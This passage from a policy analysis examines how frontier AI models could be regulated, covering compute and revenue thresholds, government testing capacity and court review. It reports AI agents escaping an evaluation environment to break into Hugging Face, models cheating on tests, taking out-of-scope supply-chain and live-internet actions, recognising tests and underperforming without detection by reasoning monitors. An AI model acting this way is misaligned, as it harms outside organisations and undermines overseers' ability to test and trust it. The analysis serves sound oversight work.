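The table shows the main tests in European law, Trump's June order and two American bills. The FRONTIER Act figures come from the July bill because Representative Trahan had not released the full text of her revision by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

| Test | Legal figure or standard | Source | When officials could first apply it |
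|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | EU AI Act | Before training |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning | FRONTIER Act | Before training |
| Training cost | More than $100 million at US cloud prices | AI Kill Switch Act | Before training |
| Revenue | At least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year | AI Kill Switch Act | After release |
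| Company size, "large" | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | FRONTIER Act | At any time, from accounts |
| Company size, "very large" | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | FRONTIER Act | At any time, from accounts |
| Tested capability | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models | EU AI Act | Once there is a model to test |
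| Classified threshold | A secret level of cyber capability | Executive Order 14409 | Once there is a model to test |
| Official designation | The Commission's judgement, using the criteria in Annex XIII | EU AI Act | Partly after release |

Compute is the easiest of these criteria to apply because developers book their computing months ahead and an auditor can check the total against a data centre's records. Lawmakers also tend to reuse each other's figures. Broadband Breakfast reports that Utah's HB 286, which failed this year, used the 10^26 threshold and reserved its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year.

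The EU's lower figure only creates a presumption, which a developer can contest. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. A developer who contests this has to argue from what the model can do, according to a law firm's summary of official guidelines, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

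The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission's *Recital 111* page gives examples of the Annex XIII criteria, including the quality of the training data, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, so a popular model would meet this criterion whether or not it was dangerous.

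A mistaken designation would be slow to correct. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must then give new reasons. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after about five months, so a model could be out of date before its developer was allowed to ask.

The EU's capability test has a different weakness, because it compares a model with the best current ones. A model that can help a novice make a nerve agent does not become safer when a better model appears. Trump's order avoids this problem by measuring cyber abilities directly, but its threshold is secret. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this secrecy with the EU's public criteria.

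Tests based on money are mainly useful for sparing small companies. The FRONTIER Act's size tiers determine how much the Commerce Department learns about a developer, while the emergency power covers every developer above the compute line. Under the House text, a large developer must publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and normally send Commerce a summary of the risks from its internal use every three months. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion but earned less than $50 million would be exempt from these duties, because a developer must meet both the spending and revenue tests to count as large. It would still have to report serious incidents. But a company with rich investors and no products is the kind that might keep its best model for internal use.

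The revenue test in the Kill Switch Act could exclude even the largest companies. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires an operator to have earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" means a particular model, the bill would not have covered Fable 5 at any time in 2026. The Department of Homeland Security could correct this through the bill's annual updates to its definitions, but it would be simpler for Congress to count all of a company's AI revenue.

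### How a fixed compute line ages

Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training data. The usual approximation gives:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

A model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations uses twelve times the EU's figure and a fifth more than the American one. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If efficiency improves threefold a year, another developer could match this model a year later with 4 × 10^25 operations. That is well below the 10^26 line, so the FRONTIER Act would not cover the new model.

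The threefold figure is close to the best-known estimate. In 2024 researchers led by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Their 95% confidence interval was five to 14 months, which makes a large difference to how long a legal computing threshold stays useful.

| Efficiency gain a year | Operations needed one year later | Time until the same ability needs less than 10^25 |
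|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (halving every 14 months) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 3 times | 4 × 10^25 | 2.3 years |
| 5.3 times (halving every 5 months) | 2.3 × 10^25 | 1.5 years |

Even this range understates the uncertainty. The estimate is based on how well models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted text, which is only loosely related to whether they can plan a cyberattack. A later study by MIT researchers found that much of the progress in that period came from methods that help large models far more than small ones, so small models may catch up more slowly. Other changes have the opposite effect. For example, developers now get better results by letting a model work longer on each question, which doesn't count towards training compute.

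Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing by four or five times a year. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers more and more models that are ordinary for their time, while missing small models that are as capable as older ones it covered. Raising the threshold would exclude the ordinary models but miss even more of the small, capable ones.

The FRONTIER Act would require the new under secretary to review the thresholds at least every two years and take advances in efficiency into account, but would only allow the thresholds to be raised. This is a mistake, since greater efficiency is the best reason to lower them. The EU gives the Commission more freedom: it must amend its threshold when necessary and add benchmarks.

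A threshold set in dollars allows more computation as computing gets cheaper, even if no one decides to raise it. With the chip and the $2 hourly price used earlier, $100 million buys about 9 × 10^25 operations at half speed, so the Kill Switch Act's threshold is currently close to the FRONTIER Act's. If the price halved, the Kill Switch Act's threshold would rise to 1.8 × 10^26 operations and would no longer cover the model in the example.

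### What solar farms show about gaming

A fixed threshold can lead developers to limit the size of their projects, as it did with solar farms in England. Until the end of 2025, a solar farm above 50 megawatts needed national consent, which took longer and cost more than permission from the council, so many developers proposed farms of 49.9 megawatts. The government concluded in 2024 that the threshold was distorting the market, because better panels had pushed medium-sized farms over it and developers were limiting their projects to stay below it. It first proposed a threshold of 150 megawatts and then settled on 100, which took effect on December 31, 2025.

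National policy measures a solar farm's capacity by the output of its inverters, which convert the panels' current for the grid, so a developer could install panels with a higher combined capacity and still report 49.9 megawatts.

The AI developer in the example could similarly stay under the threshold by training on 32 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion, which would take 9.6 × 10^25 operations and probably sacrifice little ability. It could also improve the data by having another model write some of it. Generating text takes about a third as much arithmetic per token as training on it, so a model with 500 billion parameters could write 10 trillion tokens with 10^25 operations. The EU counts computing used to generate such synthetic data. The FRONTIER Act's definition mentions the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications, but not synthetic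 data, so the developer could argue that computing used to generate it doesn't count.

Modified models are even harder to catch with a compute threshold. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Someone can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that compute.

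There is little public evidence that AI developers already shrink their training runs to stay below a legal threshold. The leading companies probably exceed both thresholds by too much to bother, and crossing one adds little burden so far. Solar developers had a stronger reason, because crossing 50 megawatts moved them into a different approval system. Few AI developers would weaken a model to stay below 10^26 if crossing it only meant notifying the government, but more would if it meant months of waiting.

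Raising the threshold, as the British government did for solar farms, would also be riskier for AI. Councils still examined the solar farms below the new threshold, but there may be nobody to examine an AI model that falls below one.

### What officials can know and undo at each stage

| Stage | What officials could learn | What they could still reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned computing, data and security, and forecasts of ability | Almost everything |
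| During training | Test results from unfinished versions | The run itself, which can pause and resume |
| Internal use | Tests of the finished model and records of its work | Access to the model, but not damage outside the company |
| Release on the developer's servers | Tests of the model with its safeguards | Access, but not harm that users have already done |
| Publication of weights | The same, plus tests after further training | Almost nothing |
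| After release | Incidents, new uses, revenue and number of users | Access, if the developer still controls the weights |

Before training, the government can stop a run without taking a product away from anyone. The main cost is idle equipment. Leaving 20,000 chips idle for 30 days would cost about $29 million at $2 per chip per hour, unless the developer had other work for them. But officials would have almost no evidence of danger. Developers can forecast fairly well how a larger run will improve a model's general performance, but they are much worse at predicting when it will gain a particular ability, such as combining several software flaws into one attack.

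A duty to notify therefore suits this stage better than a power to refuse, because an authority would rarely have good grounds for a ban. The EU already requires developers to give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the test for high-impact capabilities, which can be before training starts. An authority could use that time to check the developer's security and agree on when it will test the model.

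Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can test unfinished versions and pause without losing work. Officials would have to rely on the developer to run the tests and report the results. As a check, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors its work. These processors could confirm that a run had stayed below a computing limit without revealing the exact total. They could also require regular tests and stop the run if the model scored above a set level.

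This would be the best way to apply a capability test during training, but it is not yet a safe basis for a law. Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions may have weaker security and support only simpler rules. They also call it a "very difficult open problem" to design tests that still work on models trained to underperform on them.

Once a developer starts using a finished model internally, it can test the model thoroughly and observe it in real work, while outsiders usually see nothing. The developer can withdraw the model from its staff in minutes, but it can't undo an attack on another organisation or recover weights that someone has copied.

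### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. One was unreleased, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Between July 11 and 13, AI agents running on these models broke into Hugging Face.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

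A power limited to releases would not have covered the breach, because the model was unreleased and OpenAI had not announced a launch. Even a rule requiring notice 30 days before release might have alerted officials only weeks or months after the attack.

The FRONTIER Act would do better because it covers internal use. It also defines four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Only the last excludes behaviour during tests designed to provoke it. The bill does not define loss of control, but agents that leave their test environment and break into another company would be a strong example. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report, starting no later than July 20, when it linked the attack to its agents.

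Commerce would have received a report but might not have been able to act on it. The breach fell far short of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, so an emergency order would have needed evidence that the same models could soon cause much greater harm. Under a call-in power with a lower threshold, the incident alone would be enough to start a review.

The Kill Switch Act's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, but the bill's exclusion for testing might have covered the incident. OpenAI said the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that its evaluation qualified.

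A second obstacle is that the bill applies only to technology that an operator offers to third parties, which excludes a model that nobody outside the company can use. The annual updates could change the definitions of covered companies and technology but not the definition of an incident, so only Congress could remove the exclusion for testing.

There is good reason to exclude some tests, because developers need to provoke dangerous behaviour to find it and would do so less often if every success counted as an incident. Congress could keep the exclusion for anything that stays inside the test environment and withdraw it when a model reaches a system whose owner has not agreed to take part. The break-in at Hugging Face would then count as an incident.

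### When a release begins

Developers often give a model to selected partners before opening access to the public, so a law has to say which step counts as the release. The FRONTIER Act counts any offer to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This exception would cover a company that helped OpenAI look for faults in a new model, but probably not a bank that used the model to repair its own software. Counting the bank's access as a release is sensible because the bank depends on the model and could misuse it or let someone steal access to it.

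At this stage officials can test nearly the same product that customers will use, including its safeguards, but not every use that millions of people will find for it. According to the recital on high-impact capabilities, the European Commission might better understand a model's full range of abilities after the model reaches the market. If the developer keeps the weights, a limited first release is a good way to learn more.

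Open weights are much harder to control because nobody can recall them once they are published. A veto would therefore have little effect after publication, and the decision whether to use one should consider what the model could do after further training as well as how it behaves at release.

The FRONTIER Act partly accounts for this by listing the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification. A company that had sold access to a model for months would have to publish a new report if it released the weights, though it could do so at the same time. The Kill Switch Act is less suited to the problem because it covers companies that offer a model through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and a public download may not count as a "similar mechanism".

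Officials need to compare a model with existing open models as well as with its developer's previous one, because the effect of a refusal depends on what is already available. If people can already download an equally capable foreign model, blocking a domestic one would do little to stop attackers, which was the security specialists' complaint about the Fable 5 ban. If the new model would be clearly more dangerous than anything available, publishing it would add a risk that nobody could later remove.

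Some laws rely on revenue and user numbers, which officials can see only after a model is released. By then they can also see real attacks, new jailbreaks and what happens when customers connect the model to other tools. This evidence should let them reopen a case, but a test that depends on it comes too late for open-weight models.

### A definition that fits the evidence

The evidence favours using compute to decide which developers must give notice, and dangerous ability to decide which cases the government may call in. A statute could define a nationally significant activity roughly as follows:

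*The training, internal use, release or publication of an AI model is nationally significant if there is credible evidence that it could materially increase the risk of mass casualties, very large damage or loss of human control, compared with models and tools that are already available.*

The word "could" makes this test easier to meet than the one for a ban. The comparison with available tools would stop officials from calling in a model merely because it was new or popular. It would also have let Anthropic contest a call-in of Fable 5 by showing that GPT-5.5 could do the same work. Listing the four activities separately matters because a model may be safe enough to use inside a company or offer on its servers but too dangerous to publish.

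The duty to notify could start at 10^26 operations for planned training runs, including the computing used to generate synthetic data. It should also apply, at any size, when a developer's own tests or a body such as UK AISI find a dangerous ability, or when a model attacks or enters an outside system without permission. A threshold of 10^25 would be more cautious for publishing weights, since a mistake would be permanent. It would cover many more models, as Epoch AI had counted over 30 above 10^25 by mid-2025, but most would need only a brief check. These figures are judgements, and officials should be able to lower or raise them.

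The criteria should be public, as the Atlantic Council argues, and should describe the abilities that would trigger a review. A developer could then know that a model would be reviewed if it could substantially help someone make a nerve agent, without learning which answers would pass the test.

Better forecasts would be the strongest reason to change this definition. If developers could reliably predict dangerous abilities from a planned run, the government would have grounds to intervene before training, when stopping is cheapest. If tests proved easy to fool, officials would have to rely more on compute and incidents, which are cruder measures. If training became much cheaper or more scattered, a compute-based duty to notify would miss too many runs. Officials would then have to find dangerous models mainly by testing released ones, often too late to stop open weights from spreading.

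## Whether a central body can judge a model in the time allowed

After calling in a model, officials have to examine it before the standstill ends. Trump's June order gives them up to 30 days with a model, and a Senate bill to create an AI Safety Board would allow 45. The table compares these periods with those in planning and investment law and in the two American interventions of summer 2026.

| Process | Time allowed or taken | Rough calendar days |
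|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 restricted launch | Actual length | 12 to 14 |
| Fable 5 shutdown | Actual length | 19 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days | 30 |
| Senate AI Safety Board bill | 45 days | 45 |
| FRONTIER Act | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 for a final one | Up to 135 |
| UK investment screening | 30 working days, then up to 75 more after a call-in | 42, then up to 105 |
| New Zealand board of inquiry | Nine months | 270 |
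| English infrastructure consent | Six months to examine, three to report, three to decide | 365 |

The periods in the FRONTIER Act are how long its orders last, so Commerce would have to finish its examination before an order expires. De Mooy points out that the June order doesn't specify when the 30 days start, what would justify extending them, or what happens when they end. She would let officials close a review with a further short delay to gather evidence, provided they gave written reasons.

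Both interventions ended within three weeks, but this is poor evidence that a proper examination takes three weeks. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, and its findings had little influence on what happened. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. These negotiations probably affected the length of the ban more than any tests did.

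### What UK AISI has shown it can do

The best public evidence on government testing comes from Britain. In the two years to the end of 2025, UK AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems, close to the workload a call-in regime might create.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test from April 2026. In capture-the-flag tasks, the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to find hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, that UK AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

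Ten attempts can prove that a model is able to do something, but they give only a rough idea of how often it will succeed. With three successes in ten, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later succeeded twice in ten attempts, so this test cannot show which of the two models is the better attacker. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview then succeeded six times in ten. That rise could be luck, but the newer version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which the original had never done, and its results came only a month after the original's.

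In September UK AISI published a different kind of test, which it had run on GPT-6 Astra before release. It gave the model a simulated security exercise and checked whether it attacked software outside the permitted scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never carried out a supply-chain attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker corrupts software that other people install. UK AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

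By contrast, OpenAI's own *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. It reports about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour for Astra as for Sol across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. Both sets of results can be right, because a model may behave well in ordinary coding and badly in a hacking exercise. But a minister who saw only OpenAI's results would have missed the problem.

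UK AISI's hardest test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, contains no planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. On December 1 the institute announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

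The result is less alarming than it first appears. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that a network set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended, that no security staff were responding to the attacks, and that one of Windows' main defences was off.

For a call-in power, the timing of a test matters as much as its result. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Twelve such runs in sequence would take about eight days and cost about $2,000, and a tester could do several at once. Thirty days is therefore plenty of time to run an existing test, but far too little to build a new one. The public learned how GPT-6 Astra had performed on Zero Energy almost three months after OpenAI began releasing the model.

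Most of this evidence concerns hacking, where a computer can check whether an attack worked. Testers can't let a novice make a nerve agent to see whether a model helped, so chemical and biological reviews have to rely on experts who judge the model's answers and on safer laboratory tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Laboratory work with human volunteers could easily take longer than 30 days.

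### CAISI's record before release

CAISI has done similar work, but the public has seen less of it. In late 2024, under its former name, it joined UK AISI in testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. According to UK AISI, the two bodies jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026 and found that it trailed the leading American models in hacking. Ball and Frazier wrote in May that the leading developers were already giving CAISI their models voluntarily.

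In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Transformer notes that the developers' own reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer or reported its findings privately. Transformer also says many people consider CAISI's technical staff among the best in Washington. Without published results, Congress has little basis for deciding whether to trust CAISI with a statutory deadline.

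### What a month of tests can miss

A model can raise its score on a test by cheating. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. If a statute let officials call in any model with a horizon above 40 hours, whether it covered GPT-5.6 Sol would depend on the scoring method.

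UK AISI defines cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach a goal. Every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Simply discarding those runs would be a mistake because, although the model may be less skilled than its score suggests, its willingness to cheat is itself a danger.

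Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. UK AISI calls this the main limitation of its supply-chain results. In another experiment, an agent the institute had placed in a sealed test environment worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its staff and a timeline of some of its research. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without being detected by the systems that monitor its written reasoning. This finding makes a low score weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, though it does not show that Astra hides its abilities unprompted.

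Customers can find abilities in a model that testers missed. Testers limit how much computing a model may use on a task, and UK AISI has found that raising the limit changes the measured ability. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens. A determined attacker could pay for more tokens, connect the model to better tools or guide it by hand. If the model's weights are open, the attacker can also retrain it. In October UK AISI reported that removing dangerous data from the training of open protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it.

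Tests also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its previous estimate. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. If the length doubles every 4.7 months, a test that takes five months to build will be used on models that can complete tasks about twice as long as when the work began.

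Apart from cheating, most of these problems make a model look less dangerous than it is. A model that takes over a well-built test network can attack networks, but one that fails may have needed more time or better tools, or may not have been trying. A month's review is therefore much better for finding a reason to stop a model than for certifying that it is safe.

For models that a developer can switch off, a call-in power is preferable to licensing, because a licensing body would have to declare every model safe without enough evidence to support the claim. The argument for prior approval is stronger if missing a single dangerous model could cause an irreversible disaster.

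### Why a capability result does not decide a release

Officials could measure a model's capabilities perfectly and still have most of the decision to make, because they would also have to judge how well its safeguards work, how much good it would do, and what people can already get elsewhere. The main questions in the Fable 5 dispute were whether a narrow way around the safeguards mattered and whether GPT-5.5 could already do the same work.

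Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, while OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, a model with similar hacking ability. On UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports the sceptics' point that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is some evidence that Anthropic was too cautious. But GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards, and a few months without a disaster cannot rule out a rare one.

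UK AISI also found that two recent open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, blocking an American model might give defenders about half a year before attackers can get the same ability from an open one.

Evaluators can answer only some of these questions. They can report what the model does without safeguards, how hard those safeguards are to defeat, and how the model compares with what is already available. Whether better medical research justifies a small added risk of a cyberattack is a political judgement, and a minister who presents it as a test result is avoiding responsibility for it.

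### Money, staff and secure facilities

A loan from a federal technology fund has raised CAISI's annual budget from its usual $10 million to about $15 million this year, Transformer reports. UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. At $250,000 a year per specialist, a modest figure for this field, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers or laboratory work.

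Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has told Congress that people with the right skills can easily earn more in the private sector. He suggests bringing them into government for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. This would bring in recent experience, but an evaluator who expects to return to a developer in two years may be reluctant to upset potential employers. A bill that a House committee has approved would raise CAISI's budget to $20 million. Its sponsor, Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million, which is a third of what one month's delay cost in the earlier invented example.

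The center's leadership has been unstable, and money would not fix that. The White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April, and his successor resigned within months. Experts will be hard to recruit if they think officials will ignore their findings or dismiss their boss.

Testers also need secure facilities, because they often run dangerous models with the safeguards off. UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

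The programmer Simon Willison found the outcome unsurprising because UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' classifiers. The institute has since tightened its security, and it ran Zero Energy with the internet off. A law that makes developers hand over unprotected models should also set security standards for the government's testers, or the review could cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

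The FRONTIER Act would give most of its new work to an Under Secretary for AI Security rather than to CAISI, and critics complain that it barely creates that office. The office would have to write three sets of rules within 180 days, receive incident reports, and license and supervise the outside auditors, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But the July text establishes the Under Secretary in one line of its definitions, with no budget and no power to pay experts more than the normal government scale. An earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. Trahan's planned Office of AI Security could answer this criticism if her revision also funds it.

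### Licensed outside verifiers

Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors called independent verification organisations would do much of the examination that the government cannot. They could pay private-sector salaries, and their standing access to a developer's records would let them start work before any official deadline began to run. They could also subcontract specialised work, such as biological testing, but would remain responsible for the result.

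Under the bill, private auditors would judge both whether a model is capable of harm and whether its developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. The second is the political judgement described above, and elected officials are better placed to answer for it.

Because developers would choose and pay their auditors, an auditor with three clients could lose a third of this business by offending one of them. Evaluators who work without a statute depend on developers even more. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or drop them altogether. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the private security evaluator Irregular, thanks OpenAI for its "commitment to testing and security". The compliment may be deserved, but readers cannot tell how freely Irregular could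 criticise OpenAI.

The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether the verifiers are independent of the AI industry. These reports would reveal a lack of independence but wouldn't remove its cause. Economists led by Esther Duflo tested a stronger remedy with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

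Commerce could copy most of this. It could assign the verifiers itself, pay them from a fee on all very large developers, and have CAISI repeat a sample of their tests. Random assignment would be harder with so few qualified firms, and a verifier that moved between competing developers would need strict secrecy rules, but both problems seem manageable. A central body could then begin each case with the verifiers' work already done, though it would still need enough experts of its own to notice when a verifier was wrong.

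### Evidence that would settle the question

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI publishes how often its reviews turn out to be wrong. De Mooy asks the American government for annual figures on how many models were reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Those figures would expose delays and favouritism, but not whether the agency judged the models correctly.

To measure their accuracy, reviewers would need to record a forecast for each model, such as whether it can break into a defended network without help, and check it six months later against what testers and attackers have got the model to do. The agency could then publish how often it missed a dangerous ability and how often it raised a false alarm. Learning much this way would take years because there are so few frontier models. Even 30 reviews without a known mistake would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

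Testing evaluators on planted cases would give an answer sooner. A developer could train one copy of a model to hide a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill, leave another copy unchanged, and send both to evaluators without telling them which is which. UK AISI has already run an exercise of this kind to compare ten ways of detecting deliberate underperformance. Repeating it with a 30-day limit, and with only the access a statute would give evaluators, would show how many hidden skills a central body can find in that time.

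## Whether courts and legislatures can restrain the power

Even a well-staffed authority will sometimes misjudge a model, and a minister may delay a release for reasons unrelated to safety. The developer can then go to court. When British and American judges review planning call-ins and takeover bans, they mostly check whether the government followed the law and a fair procedure, and do not reconsider the merits. Court review is also slow, and delay matters more for AI models than for buildings.

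### What judges have done with comparable powers

In *Alconbury* (2001), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered whether a minister could decide a planning case he had taken over. One dispute concerned a freight depot on a disused airfield that the Ministry of Defence owned, so one department stood to gain from another's decision. A lower court had ruled that a minister who writes planning policy cannot also be the independent tribunal that human rights law requires. The Lords unanimously reversed that ruling. They accepted that the minister was not independent, but held that the High Court's power to review the legality of his decision was enough to satisfy that law, because planning policy should be decided by someone who answers to Parliament.

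British ministers could therefore probably call in an AI model and decide the case themselves. But the Law Lords were reassured by the role of the planning inspector, who establishes the facts at a public inquiry. An AI statute with no independent evaluator to do the same would be easier to challenge in court.

Courts can hold ministers to a policy while it lasts, but only a statute can stop ministers from dropping it. In *Save Britain's Heritage* (2018), ministers had declined to call in the Paddington Cube, a large office scheme in London, and would not explain why. The Court of Appeal found no general duty to give reasons for leaving a case with the council, but it ruled against the government because ministers had not yet withdrawn their 2001 promise to give reasons.

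The High Court's *LetterOne* judgment of November 2024 was the first on a final order under the National Security and Investment Act. In December 2022, ministers had ordered LetterOne, an investment company with Russian founders, to sell Upp, a broadband provider it had bought, because they feared that the Russian state could put pressure on some of LetterOne's owners. LetterOne argued that the procedure was unfair and that milder conditions would have dealt with the risk. The court rejected both arguments. It gave ministers wide latitude on national security and held that the company had known enough about the case against it to respond. LetterOne had already sold Upp by the time the court ruled.

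Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, did better in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). It had bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the US Navy used, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. The statute bars courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure. Before Ralls lost its property, the government had to tell it about the action, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. Ralls settled in 2015, so no court decided whether the order was justified.

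Anthropic could have cited *Ralls* in June, when it complained that the letter about Fable 5 gave no details. The government would have replied that Ralls already owned its wind farms, whereas nobody has a property right to sell technology to foreigners. That reply would be weaker if an order stopped a developer from using its own model domestically.

### Whether a licence to release a model restricts speech

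The US First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before it is published. Opponents of licensing can argue that developers express ideas in code, that a model's answers are text people want to read, and that a release permit is therefore a licence to speak.

The argument comes from the encryption disputes of the 1990s. The US government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to publish it online, where foreigners could read it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of his encryption program, Snuffle. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California ruled for him, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and courts could not review their decisions. The full court then cancelled that ruling by agreeing to rehear the case, and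 the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again.

Later decisions gave code less protection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is expressive but said judges must also consider what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function, not any idea in it.

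*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes from these cases that a licensing law could survive. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting frontier development, but the paper takes the objections seriously. It argues that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them, but probably does not protect weights, because nobody can read them. The paper compares weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and says the *Bernstein* panel denied object code protection. The panel left that question open, so the comparison has less support than the paper suggests.

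A model's output is harder to exclude from First Amendment protection. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat it as the speech of the person using the model, and the Supreme Court also protects people's right to receive speech. Mark and Scher therefore advise legislators to assume that the First Amendment applies and to give a licensing scheme four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The last three come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship.

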